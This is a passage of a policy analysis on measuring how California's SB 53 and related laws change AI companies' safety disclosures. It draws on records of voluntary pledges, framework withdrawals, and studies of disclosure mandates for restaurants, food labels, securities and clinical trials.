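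These scores do not measure the pledges' effect. Wang and colleagues scored each company at only one date, so the scores cannot be compared with earlier ones or with what companies would have scored without pledges. Only one of the eight pledges promised public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without earning a point. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges come with progress reports, partly to show whether a company did anything it would not have done otherwise.

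Comparing companies with each other does not solve this. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The 24-point difference does not measure the effect of signing early, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the pledges better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, but companies that join such an association were probably already doing this work.

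For a study of disclosure, though, the scores' reliance on public evidence is an advantage, because they show fairly directly what outsiders could find a year before SB 53 took effect. The main weakness is the coding. Two researchers separately scored every combination and agreed on 75.6% of them. Agreement beyond chance, calculated the same way as for the Transparency Index, is only about 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the Index. The vague wording of the pledges caused much of the disagreement. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news article from a year after the first pledges, quotes a researcher who pointed out that a reward program could exclude many of a model's flaws and still arguably comply.

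### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a better guide to safety frameworks because they included a specific promise with a deadline. AGORA's database entry, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduces the text, in which the companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They could withhold sensitive commercial information, and they could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly.

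METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published a framework. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in between, because IBM had only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework was about AI on devices.

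The base rate, the share of companies that did what they had promised, is therefore 12 out of 20, or 60%. It would be 70% if IBM and Samsung counted. Coders sometimes disagree about the other companies too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published a framework, but the institute's July 2026 index lists the company as having none.

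The rate is lower counting only companies that met all the terms of their promise on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories against the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. That leaves six, or 38%, whereas METR's list includes ten of the same 16. Much of the gap exists because a company could publish a framework that left out something it had promised, and some of it is due to lateness. xAI published a draft that February, but according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it consisted largely of placeholders until the company replaced it in August.

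Most of the 20 signatories are not large frontier developers, so none of these percentages is the right baseline for SB 53. Brookings named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as probable large frontier developers, and all five had published a framework. The best estimate of the voluntary publication rate for such companies is therefore close to 100%, although five cases are too few to establish this. If each company had only a 55% chance of publishing, all five would still do so about one time in 20.

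Companies also chose whether to sign. MLex (2025), a legal news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. A company with a framework nearly ready gives up little by joining that late, though only two of these four appear on METR's list of companies that have published frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no frameworks, so a base rate for the whole industry would be lower than 60%.

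METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered 12. The total was still 12 in December, after the EU's duties had begun and California had enacted SB 53. The joint promise, with its deadline, seems to have led a group of companies to publish frameworks within a few months, and most companies that missed the deadline did not publish one later. This suggests that governments can obtain a basic document without passing a law, but it does not show that the document will be good or that companies will keep it as it is.

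### Promises that companies later weakened

In many early frameworks, companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough. The Seoul text also contains such a promise, for extreme cases. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers objected in particular to conditions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently.

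Anthropic's revision is the best documented. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026. Gallagher writes that this version dropped the core commitment to pause, and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

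The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concern. But the revisions are public, and Anthropic's staff have explained why the company made its own. The disagreement is mostly about whether the changes were justified.

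The retreats are less clear evidence about disclosure, because a pause pledge is a promise about conduct, and a company can drop it while telling the public just as much as before. The same institute report found that these four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. One of the main promises in those frameworks became weaker over the same period.

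A company that has pledged to pause after a bad test result has a reason not to find or report one. Dropping the pledge weakens that reason, so it might make the company more open about its results. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had given in to it.

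Companies have also published evidence that they broke their own rules. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A study of disclosure should count this score as published, even though a study of conduct would count the release as a failure.

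The retreats are still relevant because the pressure behind them also applies to disclosure. A company that fears falling behind may decide that testing and documenting a model takes too long, or that publishing the results helps competitors. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. This prediction is stronger evidence than explanations offered afterwards, but it was about safety policies as a whole, not disclosure in particular.

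Besides the items that OpenAI and AI21 Labs dropped between editions of the Transparency Index, there are other direct cases of lost disclosure. In March 2025, METR listed persuasion among the risks that OpenAI's framework covered, but METR's December edition did not. Some companies also published system cards late or not at all. Nolan (2025) reports one such case, xAI's Grok 4, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

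### Estimating a withdrawal rate

The retention effect depends on how quickly companies would have withdrawn disclosures without a law. One way to estimate this is to count past withdrawals and divide by the amount of time in which they could have happened:

annual withdrawal rate = withdrawals ÷ (items disclosed × years observed)

METR's two 2025 editions record which of nine elements, such as capability thresholds or a schedule for evaluations, each of the 12 companies' frameworks contains. In March, the frameworks contained 84 elements in total, counting each company's separately. Nine months later, all of them remained except xAI's schedule for evaluations. That is one withdrawal in 63 item-years (84 items × 0.75 years), or about 1.6% a year.

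Two other counts from the same period use different definitions. The first covers withdrawals of whole frameworks, and none of the 12 companies on METR's list withdrew one between March and December 2025. The second covers retreats from pledges to pause development. METR found conditions for halting development at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, and at Meta, Microsoft, Magic and G42 by March 2025. Tracking all seven companies from those dates to June 2026 gives about 10.5 company-years and includes the four retreats that the Future of Life Institute reported.

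| What counts as a withdrawal | Withdrawals | Item-years | Annual rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company removes its framework | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 to 0.41 |
| A framework loses one of METR's nine elements | 1 | 63 | 0.016 | 0.0004 to 0.09 |
| A company weakens its pledge to pause | 4 | 10.5 | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.98 |

The ranges show which underlying rates could plausibly have produced each count by chance. They are wide because there are so few cases. No company removed a framework in the nine company-years observed, but that period is too short to rule out a removal rate of 41% a year.

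The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. The ranges are calculated as if each withdrawal were independent, but companies watch each other, and several of the weakened pledges refer explicitly to competitors, so four retreats in response to the same competition are closer to one case than to four. The institute also did not assess Microsoft, Magic or G42, so any retreat by them is missing from the count. The calculation also includes the time after a company has retreated, which makes 0.38 somewhat too low.

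How METR coded the frameworks matters as much as chance. Its December edition still recorded conditions for halting development at all four companies, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already revised their frameworks. A yes-or-no code does not capture a promise that is weakened but not dropped, or OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of risks. METR's coding may also have changed between the two editions, since Cohere, Meta and Nvidia gained elements even though METR lists no new version of their frameworks. If some of those gains came from reading the same text differently, the single loss could have too.

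If a company voluntarily publishes 12 items and withdraws them at a constant rate r, the share remaining after t years is e^(−rt). After three years, a law that prevented all withdrawals would have a retention effect of about half an item if the rate were 0.016, and about eight items if it were 0.38. The higher rate, from pause pledges, is probably too high for most disclosures, because pausing could cost a company far more than publishing a paragraph. The lower rate, from METR's elements, is probably too low, because companies can remove a lot of detail without removing an element. An analyst could use the two rates as the ends of a range and look for evidence on the particular items that a law covers.

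Companies' retreats from their commitments in 2026 are poor evidence of what would have happened without SB 53. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge after the law took effect, and the legal risk that precise promises now carry may have been an additional reason. Retreats before the summer of 2025 are better evidence, but there are even fewer of them.

### Voluntary disclosure under the threat of a law

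The companies made all of these pledges while governments were considering legislation. In the White House pledges, the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The record from 2023 to 2025 therefore probably overstates what companies would have disclosed with no prospect of a law.

There is no good way to measure how much government pressure increased publication, but the dates of the frameworks give a starting point. Of the five companies that Brookings named, three had published a framework by August 2024, early in the period that the Seoul commitments allowed. Meta and Microsoft followed around the deadline. If both published only because governments had asked, the rate without government pressure would be three out of five. Even this may be too high, because the first three also knew that governments were interested.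 On the other hand, Meta and Microsoft might have published later to match their competitors. With only five companies, one company's decision changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

The theory suggests that the adjustment should differ between items. Reports of capabilities would hardly change without the threat of a law, because customers reward them anyway. Fewer customers care about frameworks and safety evaluations, and more people in government read them, so these disclosures probably depend more on that threat.

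Political conditions have also changed since the pledges. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for vetting new models, and that only companies that chose to take part would know the details. Under such an arrangement, a company that wants good relations with the government can show its test results to officials and has less need to publish them. Without the state laws, public disclosure in 2026 might therefore have fallen below its level in early 2025, even at companies that were telling the government more.

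But companies still face a threat of regulation. The Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, and companies that hope for a milder law still have a reason to look responsible. An analyst who uses the record of 2024 and early 2025 as the baseline for 2026 assumes that changes in the pressure to disclose roughly cancel out. It is safer to calculate the effect with both that baseline and a lower one.

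## What studies of disclosure laws in other industries found

The state AI laws cover all the largest developers at once, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. In other industries, some disclosure laws applied to only part of the industry or took effect in different places at different times. The firms not covered show roughly what the covered firms would have done without the law. Economists have used such laws to study restaurants, food producers, traded companies and medical research. Several of their results and some of their mistakes are relevant to AI.

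### Mandatory and voluntary grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county decided to require restaurants to display their hygiene grades in their windows. The rule took effect in January 1998, but each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could choose whether to adopt it. Inspectors issued grade cards everywhere, and restaurants in cities that had not adopted the rule could choose whether to display them.

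Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this arrangement to compare mandatory with voluntary disclosure. Using inspection and sales records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, they compared each restaurant with its own earlier results.

| Change compared with the time before the cards | Mandatory posting | Voluntary posting |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score, out of 100 | +4.40 | +3.25 |
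| Revenue of a restaurant with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | Not clearly different from an A |

The first row separates the effect of a standard format from that of a duty to publish, which disclosure laws usually combine. Restaurants improved by 3.25 points when they received a card they did not have to post. The duty to post it added 1.15 points, about a quarter of the total. Someone who compared the mandatory cities only with their own past would have attributed all 4.4 points to the duty, nearly four times as much.

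But the 1.15 may be too low, because Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected their city to adopt the rule and prepared for it. If that preparation explains the whole voluntary improvement, the duty to post caused all 4.40 points. The effect of the duty therefore lies somewhere between 1.15 and 4.40 points, depending on what restaurants expected, even though the study had data on thousands of restaurants and a standard score.

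The revenue figures show why a restaurant can benefit from not posting its grade. Where posting was mandatory, an A raised revenue and a C did not, but grades made little difference where posting was voluntary. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had described posting as compulsory, so customers who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not come yet. The same ambiguity protects a silent company when outsiders don't know whether it has anything to publish.

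Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, far more than the 4.40 points that Jin and Leslie attribute to mandatory cards. They estimate that two changes to the county's scoring rules added 8.09 and 2.33 points, so about 10 of the 15 points came from a new way of measuring. The cards also seem to have changed how inspectors applied the rules. Once inspectors were issuing cards, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation to spare them a B. People who code AI companies' documents could similarly read a vague passage more generously if they know that a law now requires the item. Hiding the date and the law's name from coders, where the text allows it, reduces this risk.

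Jin and Leslie measured hygiene and sales, not how many restaurants posted their cards. A later program in Maricopa County, Arizona, gives a figure for disclosure. In 2011, the county introduced voluntary grades and let each restaurant decide whether its grade would be posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a posted grade, so a mandate with perfect compliance could have added at most 42 percentage points. Some restaurants with good grades also chose not to post them. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones, perhaps because a restaurant with an excellent reputation has little need to prove its quality.

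### A finding that a longer record overturned

In their best-known result, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, using the rest of California as the comparison. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

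Ho and colleagues reproduced the estimate from the original years of data. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and also collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. These reports are about eight times as common as hospital admissions for salmonella, so they fluctuate less by chance. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California a few years before the grade cards were introduced. Researchers traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Neighboring Orange County introduced no grades, yet its salmonella rate followed almost the same course as that of Los Angeles.

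| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced the cards | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

They also ran a placebo test, applying the original method as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. In their version of the model, the estimated drop in admissions from mandatory cards was about 27% in Los Angeles and about 24% in the counties that had changed nothing. Because the method finds a similar drop where there was no law, it can't establish that the law reduced admissions in Los Angeles.

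Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, confirming that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California but conceding that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison group.

Both explanations fit the same numbers, but the timing helps to choose between them. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) argued in their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, that a spillover should begin in Los Angeles, be strongest there and reach other counties later, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the decline began in 1994, and the statistical model estimated an equal effect everywhere within the first quarter of 1998.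 The effect disappeared when two more years of data from before the cards were added. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding that scores and revenue rose, so neither side disputes it.

A study of SB 53 could make the same mistake. If companies not covered by the law also start publishing more in 2026, they may be following the covered companies, or all of them may be responding to something else, such as a serious incident or more capable models. The test is again whether the covered companies increased their publishing first and by the most. The record should also go back to 2023. Several companies released models with late or missing reports just before mid-2025, so if the record began then, an ordinary recovery would look like an effect of the law.

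### Firms that had been silent

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods in the United States, producers of salad dressing could choose whether to label their products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined the labels with supermarket scanner data from before and after the law. Before labels were compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one but most of the fattier dressings did not, so the law could add labels only to the fattier ones.

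The unravelling argument therefore held only for the best products. The fat content of the unlabeled dressings varied widely, so a shopper couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. Once labels were compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, evidently because shoppers had not worked out from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were.

A small formula shows how much this matters for an average. Let s be the share of companies that would have stayed silent without the law, and c the share of those that publish because of it. If the law does not make any other company stop publishing, then:

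increase in the share of companies that disclose = s × c

If 10% of companies would not have disclosed without the law, even perfect compliance raises the disclosure rate by only 10 percentage points. If 70% would not have disclosed and half of them comply, the rate rises by 35 points.

The five companies that Brookings considers likely to be large frontier developers had all published a safety framework before SB 53, so s is probably close to zero for publishing a framework. It is higher for publishing the results of risk tests when a model is released. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index had not done this, though the law does not cover all nine. A study that averages the two items will produce a moderate estimate that is accurate for neither. Companies that would have withdrawn a disclosure by now without the law also count towards s.

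Securities law shows the same concentration on a larger scale. Since 1934, US law had required companies listed on stock exchanges to disclose financial information. In 1964, Congress extended this requirement to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers rather than on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) studied how investors responded. The 1964 law did not change the requirements for companies on the two main exchanges or for some of those traded over the counter, so the study used these companies as the counterfactual.

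"Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments" separates the newly covered companies by how much the law added to their duties. Some had already given shareholders part of the required information, while others had to provide audited accounts, information before shareholder meetings and details of insiders' trades for the first time. The effect it reports is for the companies with the most new duties. A similar study of AI companies would count how many of the items required by SB 53 each company had not yet published in mid-2025, then check whether companies with more missing items changed more.

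In 2014, the EU adopted a directive that required large listed companies to report on social and environmental matters. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* that covered companies then did more in these areas, such as protecting workers or the environment. The increase was concentrated in the companies that the directive affected most, which had previously reported and done little.

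### Reactions before the starting date

The directive applied to reports from the 2017 financial year onwards, but Fiechter and colleagues found that the European companies, too, had begun to increase their activities before it took effect. A company that must describe its environmental policy in its first compulsory report needs to have one by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's activity score was 50 in 2013, 54 in 2016 and 56 in 2018, while similar companies outside the directive stayed at 50. The directive's estimated effect is 2 points if measured from 2016 and 6 points if measured from 2013. The 2016 baseline already includes the company's early reaction to the directive, so measuring from 2016 understates the effect.

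Share prices react earlier still, because investors trade on what they expect. Greenstone and colleagues estimated that the most affected companies earned abnormal returns (gains that general market movements do not explain) of 11.5% to 22.1% between when the 1964 law was proposed and when it took effect. In the few weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, the abnormal return was only about 3.5%, so most of the reaction was over by the time companies sent out the new documents.

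These returns measure how much investors valued the requirements, not how much companies disclosed, and some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of company insiders. In a shorter account of the study, Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits to shareholders were much larger than the cost of complying. An analyst could not repeat this exercise with SB 53, because a safety framework has so little effect on the share price of Google or Microsoft that it would be impossible to distinguish from daily price movements.

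European companies had about three years between the directive's adoption and their first year of mandatory reporting. AI companies had only three months between the signing of SB 53 and the date it took effect, but they had seen drafts of the bill for months and were already preparing for the EU's rules. Early reactions could therefore be just as important for AI companies, but harder to attribute to a particular law.

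### Companies that avoid the duty

A firm can sometimes avoid a disclosure law by moving outside its scope. In 1999, American regulators decided that companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small companies, must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Pink Sheets, another over-the-counter market, had no such requirement (*The Twilight Zone*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), so a company could keep its shares trading by moving there.

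Bushee and Leuz, in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the costs of disclosure forced many smaller companies off the Bulletin Board. A study limited to the companies that remained would overstate how much the requirement increased disclosure. Suppose 100 companies trade on a market, 40 of them already file reports, and a new rule makes filing compulsory. If 15 of the other 60 start to file and 45 leave, the share of companies on the market that file rises from 40% to 100%, but the number filing rises only from 40 to 55.

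| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on the market | 100 | 55 |
| Companies that file reports | 40 | 55 |
| Share that file, among companies on the market | 40% | 100% |
| Share that file, among the original 100 | 40% | 55% |

The last row is the right measure because it follows the same companies throughout. Bushee and Leuz also found that the rule made shares easier to trade in companies that had been filing all along. Those companies' own duties had not changed, but the rule had improved the reputation of the whole market. Using them as an unaffected comparison group would therefore have hidden part of the rule's effect.

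The nutrition labeling law also seems to have pushed some smaller firms out of the food industry. Progressive Grocer, a trade magazine, reported on a Duke University study that found more firms with small market shares left their product categories after the law. The researchers estimated the cost of changing about 250,000 labels at $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, and such costs weigh more heavily on small producers.

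The companies that SB 53 covers are large, and none of them would give up most of its revenue to escape a reporting duty, but they could avoid disclosure in subtler ways. A developer could train a model with slightly less computing than the legal threshold. It could also use its strongest model only internally, in which case the state would receive a confidential summary and the public would get no model report. The record therefore needs a row for every important model that a company is known to have trained, even if the model was never released. A list of released models would leave out those kept internal, just as a list of companies still on the Bulletin Board leaves out those no longer on it.

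Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that a duty to publish findings can also discourage a company from looking for them. A drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish every result. They also cite a model in which firms put more effort into the qualities they must disclose and less into the rest. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so an AI company could respond by testing for fewer risks or by choosing tests it expects to pass. Researchers might detect this by counting the tests in each report, but not by counting reports alone.

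### Medical journals against the law

Medical research allows a rare comparison between a law and private pressure. For decades, researchers had called for a public register of clinical trials so that sponsors could not hide trials with disappointing results. According to a timeline by Ghersi (2007), a 1997 US law required such a register. It opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov, but many trials were not registered there.

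In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish the results of unregistered trials. Ganguli's *A Question of Quality* gives the registration deadline as 13 September 2005. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) examined the register before and after that date. HealthDay's *Policy Boosts Clinical Trial Registration in 2005* reports that the study counted 13,153 registered trials on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%.

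The jump was too sudden to be ordinary growth, and it happened at the deadline. Universities, whose researchers need publications for their careers, rushed the most to register. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin says that the public had not understood the need for registers until the scandals over the drugs Vioxx and Paxil, but she dates the surge to the journals' announcement. The journals' rule also covered trials that the 1997 law did not, so the jump does not show that 9,561 sponsors had been breaking the law.

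ICMJE (2005) complained that many trial registrations contained no meaningful information in important fields, and said that editors would treat them as inadequate. Records were more complete in October than in May, though gaps remained. The threat improved the quality of disclosure as well as the quantity, because the editors said in advance what they would reject.

In 2007 Congress also required sponsors of many trials to post their results in the register, usually within a year of a trial's completion. The law allowed heavy fines. Monique Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 13.4%. By September 2013, 38.3% had results posted, on time or late. Companies met the deadline for 17% of their trials. Academic and non-NIH government institutions,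 which had moved quickly to meet the journals' requirements, were among the least punctual, at 5.7%.

Compliance improved after the government clarified the rules, but it was still poor. In the Lancet in 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials had results posted on time, and 63.8% had results posted at all. They thought the likely reason for the poor compliance was that regulators were not enforcing the law. Enforcement is harder than rejecting a paper, which an editor can do in a minute, because a regulator has to identify a violation, build a case and risk a dispute. Sponsors had learned that regulators hardly ever did this.

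The effort required also differs, not just the enforcement. Registering a trial means filling in a form, while preparing its results can take weeks. The compliance rate also doesn't measure how much disclosure the law added. Before the law, the register had no place for results, so nearly all the results sponsors posted there were new to the register, although journals had already published some of them. The law may therefore have added a good deal of disclosure even though most sponsors didn't comply on time.

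SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's threshold, and negligible for the largest. The fine alone would rarely persuade a company to disclose something it had a strong reason to withhold. Concern for its reputation and its relations with the government might, but companies had those concerns before the law. AI companies also don't depend on a single gatekeeper the way researchers depend on journals. A large customer or cloud provider could demand a full safety report before doing business, but if several did so in the same year that a new law took effect, it would be hard to tell whether the law or their demands had led companies to disclose more.

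### From thousands of firms to about ten

Three patterns recur across these industries. Disclosure laws mostly change the behavior of firms that had not been disclosing, firms often react before the law takes effect, and unenforced duties produce much less disclosure than the law requires. These patterns are a reasonable starting assumption for AI companies, which face the same incentives, but the sizes of the effects are much harder to transfer.

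One obstacle is the number of companies. Jin and Leslie's effect of 4.40 points is about 0.4 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a restaurant's score from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations in a simple comparison of two equal groups, a study needs about this many firms in each:

n = 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.4, the formula requires 98 firms in each group. With five AI companies in each group, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8 standard deviations, or about 2 after correcting for the small sample. If companies' scores on a list of 20 items had a standard deviation of 4, a law would have to add about 8 items before a study could reliably detect its effect. Comparing each company with its own past helps by removing lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change that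 affects all of them at once, like the salmonella outbreak.

Using rare events as the outcome would make this worse. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions as an outcome in a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, but found that admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would have been unlikely to detect even a 20% reduction. Serious AI incidents are rarer than food poisoning, so for many years their number will provide almost no evidence of whether SB 53 works. Counting documents and the items in them is a better approach for a study of disclosure.

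The measures for AI are also less settled. Researchers can check whether a salad dressing has a label or a clinical trial is registered, but whether a framework adequately describes a risk threshold is a matter of judgment. Coders in existing AI studies disagreed often enough to obscure a small effect. Even for restaurants, where the county graded everyone on the same scale, revisions to the scale changed scores more than the grade cards did. Most of these studies measured what happened after disclosure, such as cleaner kitchens or higher share prices. Only the studies of dressings, Maricopa County's grades and clinical trials measured who disclosed, which is the question for AI.

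An analyst who borrowed a typical effect from the most cited examples would start with too high an estimate, because the choice of cases is itself biased. Dranove and Jin observe that legislators often act after a disaster or scandal, and conditions after an unusually bad year tend to improve with or without a law. Researchers also pay more attention to successes. Ho and colleagues call the Los Angeles study one of the few to find large benefits throughout, and contrast it with work on nursing homes, where report cards had a minimal effect, and on schools, where the effect of grades on house prices faded.

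Companies that disclose by choice expect to gain from it, so studies of them are a poor guide to what happens when a law compels disclosure by companies that expect to lose from it. Anthropic's long record of publishing, for example, is weak evidence of how xAI or Meta will respond to a legal duty to disclose.

For these reasons, it would be a mistake to use a figure such as Maricopa County's 58% as the rate at which AI companies would publish without a law. Its closeness to the 60% of Seoul signatories that published a framework is a coincidence, because the restaurants were deciding whether to show a grade that an inspector had already given them, while the AI companies were deciding whether to write a document about themselves. Such figures are more useful for testing an estimate that rests on AI evidence. Partial disclosure was usual in other industries before a mandate, which is good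 reason to doubt any estimate that every AI company would have published everything anyway, or that none would have published anything.

AI companies should publish on time under SB 53 at a rate well above the 41% that DeVito and colleagues found for trial results, at least for documents whose absence is easy to see. Thousands of late trial results could go unnoticed because nobody was reading the whole register. There are only about ten AI developers, so a single journalist can check whether each new model came with its report, as happened with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 before any state law required one. The detail inside the documents takes an expert to judge, so the trial findings are a more realistic warning about how companies will comply there.

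## Timing disclosures against the dates of the law

When a law covers all the largest developers at once, the dates of their publications are some of the best evidence of its effect. If a company publishes a document days before a legal deadline and nothing else explains the date, it probably published then because of the deadline. To check this, the analyst first lists every date on which the law became more likely or more binding, then lists other events that could have prompted a publication, such as summits, model releases and incidents. The analyst then compares the publications with both lists. Finally, the analyst runs a placebo test like the one on restaurant grades in Los Angeles, but using dates with no deadline.

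### The legal calendar

A bill may not contain disclosure duties when it is introduced. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* dates the proposal to 7 January 2025, but the bill at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Six months later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that added the disclosure duties. Companies that published a framework in early 2025 may have expected some law, but they could not have been responding to SB 53's disclosure duties.

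| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a stricter bill |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 without disclosure duties |
| 17 June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its final report |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces disclosure duties for SB 53 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice |
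| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 5 September 2025 | Legislators amend SB 53 again |
| 29 September 2025 | The governor signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York amends its law |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains enforcement powers |
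| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect |

The calendar also shows where timing cannot help. Wiener announced the disclosure duties one day before the EU published its Code, and CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates Anthropic's decision to sign the Code to 21 July. Suppose disclosure in each quarter follows

Y = a + bC + cE

where C is 0 before California's announcement and 1 from then on, and E does the same for the EU Code. In quarterly data, C and E are equal in every quarter, so an analyst can estimate b + c but not b or c alone. More companies would not help, unless some of them faced only one of the two sets of rules.

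The best dates for separating the effects of the California and EU laws are 1 January 2026, when only California's law took effect, and 2 August 2026, when only the EU's enforcement powers did.

### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind list the dates of their framework versions on their websites, and most of the other dates below also come from the companies' pages. The date of OpenAI's first framework is from AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The table omits four smaller revisions that Anthropic made between April and July 2026.

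| Date | Publication | Nearby events | Likely reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | White House pledges in July | Company's choice |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | No deadline | Company's choice |
| 17 May 2024 | Google's first framework | Seoul summit days later | Summit |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | SB 1047 veto two weeks earlier | Review of the policy's first year |
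| February 2025 | Google, version 2.0 (4 February); first frameworks from Meta and others | Seoul deadline on 10 February | Summit deadline |
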